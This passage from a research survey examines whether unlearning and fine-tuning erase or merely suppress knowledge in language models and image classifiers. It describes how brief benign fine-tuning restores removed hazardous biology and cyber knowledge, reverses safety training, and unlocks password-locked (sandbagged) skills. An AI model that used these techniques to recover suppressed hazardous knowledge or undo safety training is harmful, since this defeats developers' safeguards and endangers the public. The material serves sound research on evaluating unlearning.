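Hu, Fu and colleagues also had a model memorize text from one of the novels and then unlearn it. Fine-tuning on general descriptions of the main characters, written by GPT-4, made the model reproduce the memorized text word for word. They also fine-tuned models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge on general background from public articles, and the models again gave answers that unlearning had suppressed.

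Even fine-tuning on ordinary web text can restore removed knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, removed biology knowledge from two models using RMU and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the outputs on other text. They then fine-tuned the models on a general collection of web pages. The Llama model treated with RMU rose from 13.6% to 69.5% on biology questions, compared with 69.6% for the original model. The fine-tuning lasted 1,000 steps, but 100 were enough in most cases.

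Together with the MMLU result, this means recovery after RMU does not depend on the subject of the new text. Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning adds something like a filter that blocks the answers but leaves the information in place.

### Topic or sentence structure

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) measured how much recovery depends on the fine-tuning text. Their benchmark, BLUR, supplies text at three levels of relatedness to the unlearned material. For the Harry Potter novels, the closest text is about Harry himself, the next is about wizards and magic in general, and the last is *lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler text. For a set of questions about famous people, the closest text is about films and celebrities, and the next is about car brands. The scores below measure how much of the original model's answer reappears in the same word order, with 1 meaning all of it.

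| Removed knowledge | Method | After unlearning | Closest text | Less related text | Filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
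| Famous people | NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that closely related text recovers more of the unlearned knowledge. That holds for the first two subjects, but for famous people, text about cars worked about as well as text about celebrities, and filler slightly lowered the scores.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found two flaws in the comparison. The three kinds of text differed in length, and BLUR trained for a fixed number of passes through each, so the longer texts got more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, which makes a single measurement at the end unreliable. With the same number of steps for each text, and with the best score along the way instead of the last, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. Lorem ipsum did about as well as the other two on the Harry Potter questions. (Taking the best of several noisy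 scores flatters every text a little, so the filler result is less impressive than it sounds.)

The paper argues that sentence structure, more than topic, causes fine-tuning to bring back unlearned information. A further experiment on TOFU tested whether a model could again give the full names of unlearned authors when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors in the same wording. After 50 steps of gradient ascent to unlearn the names, fine-tuning on questions about the same authors brought back none of them, however long it continued. Fine-tuning on questions with the same wording brought names back after a few steps.

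The result is more striking than it first appears because the questions about the same authors reveal the answers, such as the fact that the author with the missing name was born in Kuwait City. The similarly worded questions contain none of the missing names, so the model must have got those names from its weights.

As the first section described, unlearning on TOFU mostly removes a sentence pattern, and similar wording restores it. In the unlearned models, gradients from similarly worded questions also pointed in nearly the same direction as gradients from the removed questions. Gradients from questions about the same authors were much less closely aligned with them.

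Sentence structure cannot be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning on Doshi and Stickland's web pages restored the model's knowledge of biology, even though the pages did not look like multiple-choice biology questions. The TOFU experiments also used methods that act on outputs and single out a sentence pattern. RMU does not single one out, so there is less reason to expect its effects to depend on sentence structure.

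### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both kinds of method. They collected the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on forget-set text and found their *principal components*, which are the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to it, and so on. The first few components, the dominant ones, account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

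Unlearning mainly shifted the activations along the dominant components. Further fine-tuning reversed those shifts, often by more than 90%, but reversed shifts along the minor components much less. The dominant components reflect what forget-set texts have in common. This would explain why fine-tuning on some facts brings back others, since it would undo a shift that all the facts share.

The reason resembles what happened in the linear network, where training changed weights only in the directions that the data covered. Xiao and colleagues approximate the deep network by a linear one and derive that fine-tuning reverses a fraction of about

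1 − exp(−*c*·σ²·*T*)

of the shift along a component, where σ² is the variance of the activations along it, *T* is the number of steps, and *c* is a constant. If fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the shift along one component, it has reversed only about 2% of the shift along another with a hundredth of the variance. The formula inherits the weaknesses of the linear approximation, but the measurements do not depend on it.

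### Methods that resist recovery

If shifts along minor components last longer, an unlearning method that uses only those should be harder to undo. Xiao and colleagues tested this with Deeb and Roger's design. They combined an earlier method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), with their own, minor component unlearning (MCU). CIR removes the dominant components from each training step, and MCU removes them from the loss. They applied both to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer to be perpendicular to their original outputs. Each entry in the table gives the percentage of correct answers on the facts left out of the fine-tuning, before and after it.

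| Method | Computer security | Biology | Event dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 27.9 → 63.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

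NPO and plain RMU behaved much as Deeb and Roger would have predicted, although RMU held out better on biology. But the model in the last row stayed close to chance on biology after the same fine-tuning that raised the NPO model slightly above the original model's score. It also kept nearly all its general ability, scoring 64.5% on MMLU against 65.1% for the original. Adding MCU also reduced recovery in two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

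Xiao and colleagues then tried a stronger test, in which the experimenter also has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. This makes little sense as an attack, because anyone with the original model already has the knowledge, but it is quite a demanding search for traces. Accuracy on the left-out biology facts rose only from 23.9% to 28.0%.

This is good evidence that unlearned knowledge does not always come back easily, but weaker evidence that it was erased. By the formula above, shifts along minor components take far longer to reverse, and that would be equally true if the facts were still stored and the shifts only blocked access to them. Xiao and colleagues also argue that gradients along minor components tend to cancel out across examples, so even very long fine-tuning would not restore what was there. In either case, the test measures how well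 fine-tuning reverses the shifts and gives little evidence about whether the facts remain. Deeb and Roger had raised the same concern about methods designed to make fine-tuning slow. They tested one of these, RepNoise, and accuracy returned once they tried a wider range of fine-tuning settings. Dang and colleagues concede that their own variants of misdirection may only mask knowledge.

Better forget sets can also help. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* used GPT-4o to rephrase the TOFU questions in many different ways before unlearning, so that the effect would not be concentrated on a single sentence pattern. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, fine-tuning with the original wording brought back no names. The model also lost less of what it was supposed to keep, since it needed fewer steps to forget. However, these facts were learned in fine-tuning, and such facts are easier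 to erase.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents JensUn and tests it on facts from pretraining. The method trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set and to keep its original outputs on everything else. Both objectives use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its gradient is very small at first. If the model gives the first word of "No idea" a probability of 0.001, the gradient's size is about 0.007, compared with about 2 for the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence. The smaller initial updates avoid the early damage that the Kullback–Leibler divergence caused in the paper's experiments.

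Singh and colleagues counted a fact as forgotten only if a model answered every version of a question about it wrong. They asked each question in up to 15 paraphrases, with and without other answered questions before it. On a set of little-known facts, a small Llama model treated with the unlearning method JensUn got none right. They report that after 400 steps of unlearning, the model recovered little when fine-tuned on unrelated topics or on the retain set, while the facts came back in models treated with the other methods they compared. Fine-tuning on part of the forget set restored little or nothing of the rest. Storing the weights at lower precision, which can bring back removed knowledge in other models, also restored little or nothing.

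These results are surprising because JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea", which sounds like plain suppression. The number of unlearning steps may be part of the reason. Hu, Fu and colleagues also found that recovery gets harder the longer unlearning lasts, and JensUn can run for a long time without severely damaging the model. But the evidence for JensUn's resistance comes from its own developers, and Xiao and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

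### New learning, general repair and hidden knowledge

Fine-tuning could restore an unlearned model's answers even if the model retained no hidden knowledge. The new training data might teach the answers, or it might repair general damage caused by unlearning.

Testing with invented facts is the best way to rule out that fine-tuning taught a model the answers instead of recovering them. A model cannot infer a random birthday from other random birthdays, as Deeb and Roger's control confirmed. The author names and missing book titles in the TOFU experiment are just as arbitrary. A model also cannot derive the exact wording of a memorized passage from a description of the novel's characters.

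Evidence from real facts is less secure, because researchers have to judge whether the groups of facts are independent. Fine-tuning on hundreds of event dates might teach a model something about which years tend to be the right option. The methods that resist recovery provide a check on this, although Xiao and colleagues did not intend them as one. The model treated with RMU, CIR and MCU had the same fine-tuning on event dates as the others but reached only 33.7%. If the fine-tuning data had revealed the left-out dates, this model should have learned them too, unless its unlearning also stopped it from learning new things about dates. The rise to 64.3% in the model treated with RMU alone therefore comes mostly from knowledge already in its weights.

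Repair is a more plausible explanation, particularly for Doshi and Stickland's results. The table shows the condition of their models after unlearning biology. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A value of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones.

| Model and method | Perplexity before and after unlearning | Biology accuracy, original | After unlearning | After unlearning, answered questions only | After fine-tuning on web text |
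| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 7.9 → 2.1 billion | 64.6% | 7.4% | 47.2% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 7.9 → 10.3 | 64.6% | 9.7% | 38.6% | 59.9% |
| Llama, LLMU | 13.6 → 2,870 | 69.6% | 11.7% | 57.2% | 71.3% |
| Llama, RMU | 13.6 → 38.6 | 69.6% | 13.6% | 34.2% | 69.5% |

All four unlearned models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because they often failed to give a valid answer. Some of the recovery is therefore a regained ability to answer multiple-choice questions. If the questions that the Llama model treated with RMU left unanswered were no easier than the rest, answering them all would have raised its score to about 34%, which leaves the other 35 points unexplained. For the Llama model treated with LLMU, the same effect would explain most of the rise. But 57% of that model's valid answers were already correct, so it had evidently kept much of its biology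 knowledge.

The objection that fine-tuning repairs general damage from unlearning differs from the objection that it teaches the model new facts. If repair lets a model produce a fact that the new data does not contain and that nobody could guess, the fact was still in the weights. The damage had only blocked access to it, so the fact was suppressed. Repair is a serious problem only where a model can score better without knowing more, for example by reasoning its way to an answer. Deeb and Roger reduced this risk by excluding questions that test skills from their version of WMDP.

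The BLUR scores are the most vulnerable to this problem. They count words shared with the original answer, so a model that resumes writing normal sentences can gain points without getting any facts right. Singh and colleagues compared such scores with human judgements on 360 answers and found poor agreement. The return to normal sentences may fully explain the small gains from lorem ipsum. Hu, Fu and colleagues' results on hazardous knowledge have a similar weakness, because a language model graded the answers and the new text covered related topics.

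Deeb and Roger's control model had never learned the birthdays, but it had not gone through unlearning either. A stricter control would apply the same unlearning and fine-tuning to a model never trained on the facts in question. It would have the same damage to repair but no earlier knowledge to recover. This would probably change little for arbitrary facts, since repairing the damage cannot supply a random date. For broad subjects such as biology, where a capable model can work out many answers, it would show how much of the recovered score depends on what the model once knew.

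## Capabilities suppressed by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often stops a model from showing a skill that nobody meant to remove, for instance when a developer trains it to do one narrow job. Such training doesn't penalize keeping the old skill in the weights, so it is more likely to suppress the skill than to erase it.

### A small change on top of an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose skills they knew in advance. They made some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained others on strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar. The networks could count how often a chosen letter occurs in a string, and the researchers then fine-tuned them to count a different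 letter.

In one version, nearly all the counting examples in pretraining asked for the number of *a*s. The fine-tuning examples asked for the number of *b*s, and each string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. A network could get every answer right by counting the *a*s and adding one. This shortcut correctly gives 4 for a string with three *a*s and four *b*s, but it also gives 4 for a string with three *a*s and seven *b*s. The fine-tuned networks did well only on strings that fitted the pattern, which suggests they had learned the shortcut.

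Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*, a small, localized change that alters what a network does with an old skill but leaves the skill itself in place. They tested this by pruning, or removing parts of the network. After gentle fine-tuning, pruning 5 to 15 well-chosen neurons restored the ability to count *a*s and damaged the ability to count *b*s. Removing so few neurons is very unlikely to teach a network to count, so the old skill must still have been there. They also trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's activations. The probe could still recover the number of *a*s from the middle layers, much as it could before fine-tuning.

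These results depend on the learning rate. When the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining average, the old computation survived. When it was a tenth, the probe became less accurate in networks that had rarely counted *b*s in pretraining. In the Tracr networks, the higher rate changed which letters the network attended to, but only when the fine-tuning data did not allow the shortcut.

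### Old skill or general aptitude

Jain and colleagues also retrained the networks to count *a*s. As a control, they trained a network on the same task that had learned to count *b*s in pretraining, so it had a general ability to count but no practice counting *a*s.

The control reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate, after about 4,500 steps. Networks that had learned the shortcut took about 3,000 steps, a savings of about a third. Networks that had often counted *b*s in pretraining, and so had less need of a shortcut, began to do well within 100 to 1,000 steps. The advantage over the control is evidence that a trace of the particular skill remained, although savings of a third are modest for a skill that pruning could restore almost at once.

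In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took small language models that write children's stories, fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control's pretraining data had no stories with a twist. The table gives the percentage of stories that another language model judged to have a twist, for the higher of two learning rates.

| Earlier training | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
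| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twists, then filtered stories | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Twists, then filtering with randomization | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists, then filtering with "mix and match" | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| No twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Only the model trained with randomization started level with the control, so only its speed can be fairly compared with the control's. It was ahead after 30 and 300 steps, but the control had caught up by 3,000. The figures are rough, because all but one are multiples of 1/16, rounded to the nearest percent, and each may come from as few as 16 stories. The training loss is firmer evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the control.

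### Skills behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid skills in larger models. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one otherwise. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs like those of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password.

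For tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on one good answer was often enough to restore most of the skill. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, needed a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a whole program. Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. On two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's answers slightly raised accuracy, even though those answers could hardly have taught the skill.

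Fine-tuning on poor examples restored performance only partly. After training on answers from an older 7-billion-parameter model, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed far below their own performance with the password, however many answers they saw. They also fell short at explaining mistakes in code when trained on reference explanations. They came very close to full performance when the examples came from the strong model they had originally imitated, so the shortfall probably came from the examples rather than a missing skill.

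These experiments compare the locked model with the same model given the password. This comparison proves that the skill is in the weights, so the experiments mainly test methods of recovering it, as the experiment with Deeb and Roger's half-frozen model did. A failure therefore shows a limit of the method, not the absence of the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without showing the model any examples. This worked poorly for mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because it produced too few correct answers to reward. Someone testing it without the password could easily have concluded that it lacked the skill.

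A password-locked model is more likely to retain a suppressed skill than a model given ordinary fine-tuning, because its training reinforces the skill on every prompt that contains the password. The lock may also be unusually shallow. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter networks, networks that learned the skill and the lock together from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that had the lock added by fine-tuning.

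More recent work extends the result to models with up to 32 billion parameters and reduces the worry that fine-tuning teaches the skill again. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing the activations of eleven password-locked models, without changing their weights, restored performance on multiple-choice questions about as well as fine-tuning did. The exceptions were models treated with circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the activations behind unwanted outputs. An earlier benchmark had found that methods of this kind failed.

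### The pull of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining when it is fine-tuned further, and that this takes much less data than the original fine-tuning did. They call this tendency *elasticity*.

Ji and colleagues measure how well a model compresses a dataset. If a model gives the next token a probability of *p*, an efficient code can store that token in −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of ½ takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. The *compression rate* is the length of the encoded text divided by its original length, so it falls as the model gets better at predicting the text. They adjust this rate to make different datasets comparable, and derive that a small amount of new data changes the model's fit to each older dataset in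 inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes roughly 1,000 times as much. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring, which stretches less.

The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the data together, so it does not account for the order of training. It gives a reason why a small dataset might lose out to a large one, but only experiments can show that anything from pretraining survives later training.

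In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate another's answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The result could also mean that answers from less-trained versions are easier for any model to predict.

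The other main experiment fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models that had seen more of the safe or positive examples started the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Starting higher could explain why their scores fell further, but not why they ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the training examples that differ most from what the safe model would have predicted contribute most to its return to its earlier behavior.

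Ji and colleagues compared different amounts of training and different model sizes. To attribute the return of unsafe answers to pretraining, they would also need a model pretrained without unsafe text. Without that comparison, the return might be fast only because capable models learn unsafe answers quickly.

The same doubt applies to reversing safety training in general. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may put an unwanted behaviour back instead of uncovering it. The doubt is stronger for a model's willingness to answer than for its knowledge. Whether to refuse is a simple choice, and a few examples could teach it to a model that had never made it before. But accurate answers on subjects those examples do not cover must come from knowledge already in the weights, as in Deeb and Roger's test. Fast reversal is therefore good evidence that knowledge survived safety training,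 but much weaker evidence that the model's earlier willingness to answer did.

### What the fine-tuning itself leaves behind

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) repeated the reversal experiments on newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They confirmed the fast return and found that it happened in both directions. Safe models became unsafe, and models fine-tuned to give harmful answers returned to harmless ones after a few steps on ordinary data. The length of the first fine-tuning did not affect the speed of the return, which does not fit Ji and colleagues' finding that more training makes it faster.

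The variety of the examples mattered more. Models that had learned to refuse in one fixed wording lost their safe behaviour faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when both started with the same safety score. This also happened when the later training had nothing to do with safety.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the original fine-tuning as a third stage, starting from versions of the models whose scores were as close as possible to the score before any of this training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models learned in the third. If the earlier fine-tuning had left nothing behind, they should all have learned at about the same speed. Elasticity does not predict this difference in speed, because a pull towards pretraining should not depend on how much safety training a model once had.

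The experiments varied the amount of earlier training while holding the starting score roughly constant. The first stage therefore probably left a trace, but the trace may not be specific to safety, because more training on safe answers also gives a model more practice with their length and style. A comparison with models first trained on unrelated answers in the same style would help separate the effects of safety and style. The experiments also show that a model can hold traces of opposite kinds of training at once, since a safety-trained model can quickly become unsafe and then quickly become safe again.

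### Losing a skill to unrelated training

A later stage of training can suppress a skill without containing any examples that oppose it. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter model that already solved 94.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The first copy was trained on 579 of the model's own correct solutions, about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 different solutions, once each. Both copies then solved about 95% of the problems. After 20 updates on everyday instructions at a high learning rate, the first copy fell to 59.3%, while the second stayed at 94.7%. In the same experiment with a 35-billion-parameter model, the copies scored 50.8% and 91.0%, respectively.

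One update on new mathematics solutions brought the damaged copy back to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap to the other copy. Because these solutions could have taught the damaged copy mathematics, Sheikh also trained it on answers to general questions that showed how to lay out a chain of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these answers also closed 98% of the gap. The control, the copy trained on varied solutions, barely changed when it received the same mathematics training.

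This experiment separates recovery from new learning unusually well, but it is less informative about storage. Sheikh used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so the model's mathematical skill was certain to remain in the fixed weights. The experiment does show how little training it took to regain access to that skill, and that prompting alone was not enough. Repeatedly telling the model to continue whenever it stopped early recovered only 41% of what it had lost.

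### How long suppression lasts

The wrapper account describes networks after limited fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned for much longer and found that the old skill eventually disappears too. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these expansions.

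The networks soon stopped producing the missing expansions but could still interpret them. When Luo and colleagues replaced a permitted expansion in the input with a missing one of the same meaning, the activations hardly changed, and the networks still predicted the rest of the text well. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two kinds of loss also depended differently on the learning rate η. The networks were trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that changes each weight by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. A weight moves about η*t* in *t* steps if they all point the same way, but only about η√*t* if they point randomly back and forth, because they mostly cancel. With η = 0.001, moving a distance of 1 takes about 1,000 steps in the first case and 1,000,000 in the second. The time the old outputs took to disappear fitted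 steady movement, while the time the networks took to lose the ability to interpret them fitted random movement. When Luo and colleagues changed the loss function so that it no longer pushed against outputs that were already very unlikely, the ability to interpret them faded just as before. Strong enough weight decay made it fade sooner, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights could preserve it.

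Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, and its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after that. When they reintroduced French before this deterioration, the model recovered it immediately, but after the deterioration it relearned French much more slowly. Relearning therefore slowed with the loss of the representations, not with the earlier loss of French output. In code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they saw the two stages only in some cases. The wrapper account thus applies only to a period of fine-tuning, and a model trained far enough past it may have little left to recover.

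Suppression can make relearning slower than learning for the first time. *DETER* (2026) applied suppression to medical text during pretraining instead of afterwards, and compared the resulting models with models trained with that text filtered out. The suppressed models needed substantially more fine-tuning on medical papers than the filtered ones to match a model trained on everything. By the definition in the first section, their savings would be negative. The slowness may partly reflect broader damage, since suppression also weakened medical ability beyond the documents it targeted. It is still a trace of the earlier training, though not a sign of stored medical knowledge, and testing only for unusually fast relearning would miss it.

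## Comparisons with networks that never saw the removed data

The finding in *DETER* that suppression slowed relearning depended on a second set of models, which had never been trained on the medical text. Few relearning tests on language models have such a control, which makes it hard to tell returning knowledge from new learning or general repair. A control that gets the same fine-tuning has the same opportunity to learn from the new data, but its gains cannot come from memory of the removed data. Only the amount by which the unlearned model outperforms the control suggests that the removed data is still in the weights. An unlearned model therefore passes the test if it does no better on the forget set than the control after the same training.

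### Forgetting 500 photographs

Retraining a leading language model as a control is far too expensive, but a small image classifier takes about three hours to train on one graphics processor. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used such classifiers for this reason in *From Dormant to Deleted*. Images also make the forget set exact, because researchers can remove 500 particular pictures from a dataset but can't list every document that contributes to a language model's knowledge of biology.

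Their main network was a ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, then made it unlearn 500 of the 5,000 airplanes. Each unlearning method ran for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. They then fine-tuned every unlearned network, and a control retrained without the 500 pictures, for ten epochs (about 3,900 steps) on only the retain set, the 49,500 pictures that were left.

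The control classified slightly under half of the forgotten airplanes correctly before this fine-tuning and almost exactly as many afterwards. For several of the unlearning methods, accuracy also started at around 50% but rose to nearly 100%.

SCRUB pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original network's outputs, and keeps its outputs on the retain set close to them. Circuit breaking does something similar with the network's activations. Random relabelling gives each forgotten picture a new random label at every step. Although the methods differ, none of them requires the weights to move far from their original values, and all three left networks that recovered almost completely.

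The control's flat score rules out new learning, because the retain set evidently doesn't contain what a network needs to classify these airplanes. It also rules out general repair as the main explanation, because a network that regained all its general skill but kept no trace of the 500 pictures should score about 50%, like the control.

An ordinary test of the outputs would have missed the difference. Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a simple membership-inference attack, which uses a network's loss on a picture to guess whether that picture was in its training data. The attack was right 51.6% of the time for the SCRUB network and 52.2% for the control, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so by this measure SCRUB had succeeded. The attack was clearly effective only against random relabelling, where it was right 94.8% of the time.

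In another version of the experiment, the 500 pictures came from all ten classes. The control's accuracy on them started very low and stayed low, while many of the unlearned networks again reached nearly 100%. Adding 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures to the fine-tuning data slightly raised the control's accuracy on the rest when the forgotten pictures were all airplanes, but not when they came from all ten classes.

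Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once. A 50-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences between methods are less certain.

### Why the pictures had to be unusual

Siddiqui and colleagues used published scores to choose the 500 airplane pictures that networks recognize least reliably without having trained on them.

When the networks unlearned the most typical airplanes instead, the control classified almost all of them correctly even though it had never seen them. This left an unlearned network almost no room to outperform the control, whatever its weights contained. Choosing the pictures at random gave nearly the same result, because most pictures in a class are typical of it.

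The experiment can therefore detect a trace only where a network needs to have seen the example to get it right. Typical pictures may also leave traces, but this experiment can't detect them. The same limit applies to tests on text. Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays work well because a model that never saw them gets them wrong, as with the odd airplanes. A test using facts that a model could work out from the rest of its training would be uninformative, as it is for typical airplanes.

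### Why old pictures work better than new ones

Fine-tuning on the retain set might have restored recognition of the forgotten airplanes just by giving the network more practice with pictures. To check, Siddiqui and colleagues took a network unlearned with SCRUB and replaced the retain set with either CIFAR-10's test pictures, which the network had never trained on, or heavily compressed copies of them. Both led to weaker recovery than pictures from the original training did, particularly when the fine-tuning data included few or none of the forgotten pictures.

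A linear network with two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose the retain example is (1, 1) → 2 and the forget example is (1, 0) → 3. The weights (3, −1) fit both. A control that starts at (0, 0) and is trained only on the retain example ends at (1, 1), where it outputs 1 for the forget example instead of 3. The forget example is atypical because training on the retained data alone leads to the wrong answer for it.

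If unlearning lowers the first weight until the forget output matches the control's, the weights become (1, −1), and the network outputs 0 instead of 2 for the retain example. Fine-tuning on the retain example alone then raises both weights equally until the error is gone, at (2, 0). This also raises the forget output from 1 to 2, halfway back to 3. The control already fits the retain example, so the same fine-tuning leaves it at (1, 1).

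The recovery happens because the original weights fitted the retain example exactly, so correcting the error on it moves the network back towards them. A new picture has no such connection with the original weights, which may never have classified it correctly. This is only a plausible explanation for the deep networks. Unlearning methods such as SCRUB also train on the retain set, so they leave smaller errors there than the example does. Siddiqui and colleagues do not give a mechanism, but they point out a resemblance to an earlier finding that models trained repeatedly on the same documents in a fixed order start to improve on a document shortly before they are trained on it again.

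### Distance and barriers

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the unlearned networks recovered because unlearning had barely moved them. They compared each network with the original using two measures. One was the *L2 distance*, which is the ordinary straight-line distance applied to millions of weights. If θ is the list of original weights and θ′ the list after unlearning, the distance is

√(Σ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²).

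The other was *linear mode connectivity*. For each mixing value *m* between 0 and 1, they built a network with the weights (1 − *m*)θ + *m*θ′ and measured its accuracy. Two networks are linearly connected if accuracy stays high for every *m*, and there is a barrier between them if it drops sharply somewhere in between. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the two-weight network have a barrier at their midpoint.

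A barrier separated the control from the original network, even though both were trained from the same random weights. SCRUB left no such barrier, and SCRUB, circuit breaking and random relabelling all moved the weights only a short distance. Two older methods that resisted recovery better moved the weights further and created a barrier. Both fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights, one with ordinary weight decay and the other with a penalty on the weights' absolute sizes. Fine-tuning without shrinking the weights did not remove the forget set at all.

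To test whether separation itself helps, they designed three methods that force the weights apart:

- Weight distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. With 11 million weights, the noise moves the network a distance of about 66.
- Distance regularization fine-tunes on the retain set with an extra term in the loss that rewards distance from the original weights.
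- Connectivity-based fine-tuning creates a barrier by training the network so that the midpoint between it and the original performs badly.

Noise and distance regularization resisted recovery much better than the older methods. Connectivity-based fine-tuning was less effective, although it produced a larger barrier than other methods. It had moved the weights relatively little, so Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance predicts recovery more reliably than connectivity does. On CIFAR-100, however, connectivity-based fine-tuning did resist recovery. The new methods could also strengthen a network already treated with SCRUB or circuit breaking. TAR, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, added no protection.

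The table gives percentages for noise and for the weight-decay method on CIFAR-10. The control stays slightly below 50% on the forget set throughout.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after fine-tuning on the retain set | Test set, after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight decay | 1 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 93.71 |
| Weight decay | 10 | 94.50 | 99.28 | 93.37 |
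| Weight decay | 50 | 60.00 | 82.16 | 93.08 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.75 | 66.14 | 92.80 |
| Noise | 1 | 43.50 | 61.07 | 90.14 |
| Noise | 10 | 52.75 | 61.38 | 89.86 |
| Noise | 100 | 45.75 | 58.59 | 89.64 |

Noise worked after a single epoch, which saves time. Unlearning for 100 epochs took about two and a half hours, compared with three for the original training, so a developer with that much time might as well retrain from scratch.

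The networks that resisted recovery were also less accurate. After fine-tuning, the noise networks scored three to four points below the weight-decay network that had unlearned for only one epoch and had barely changed. Siddiqui and colleagues found that, across all their methods, the most resistant networks had the lowest test accuracy.

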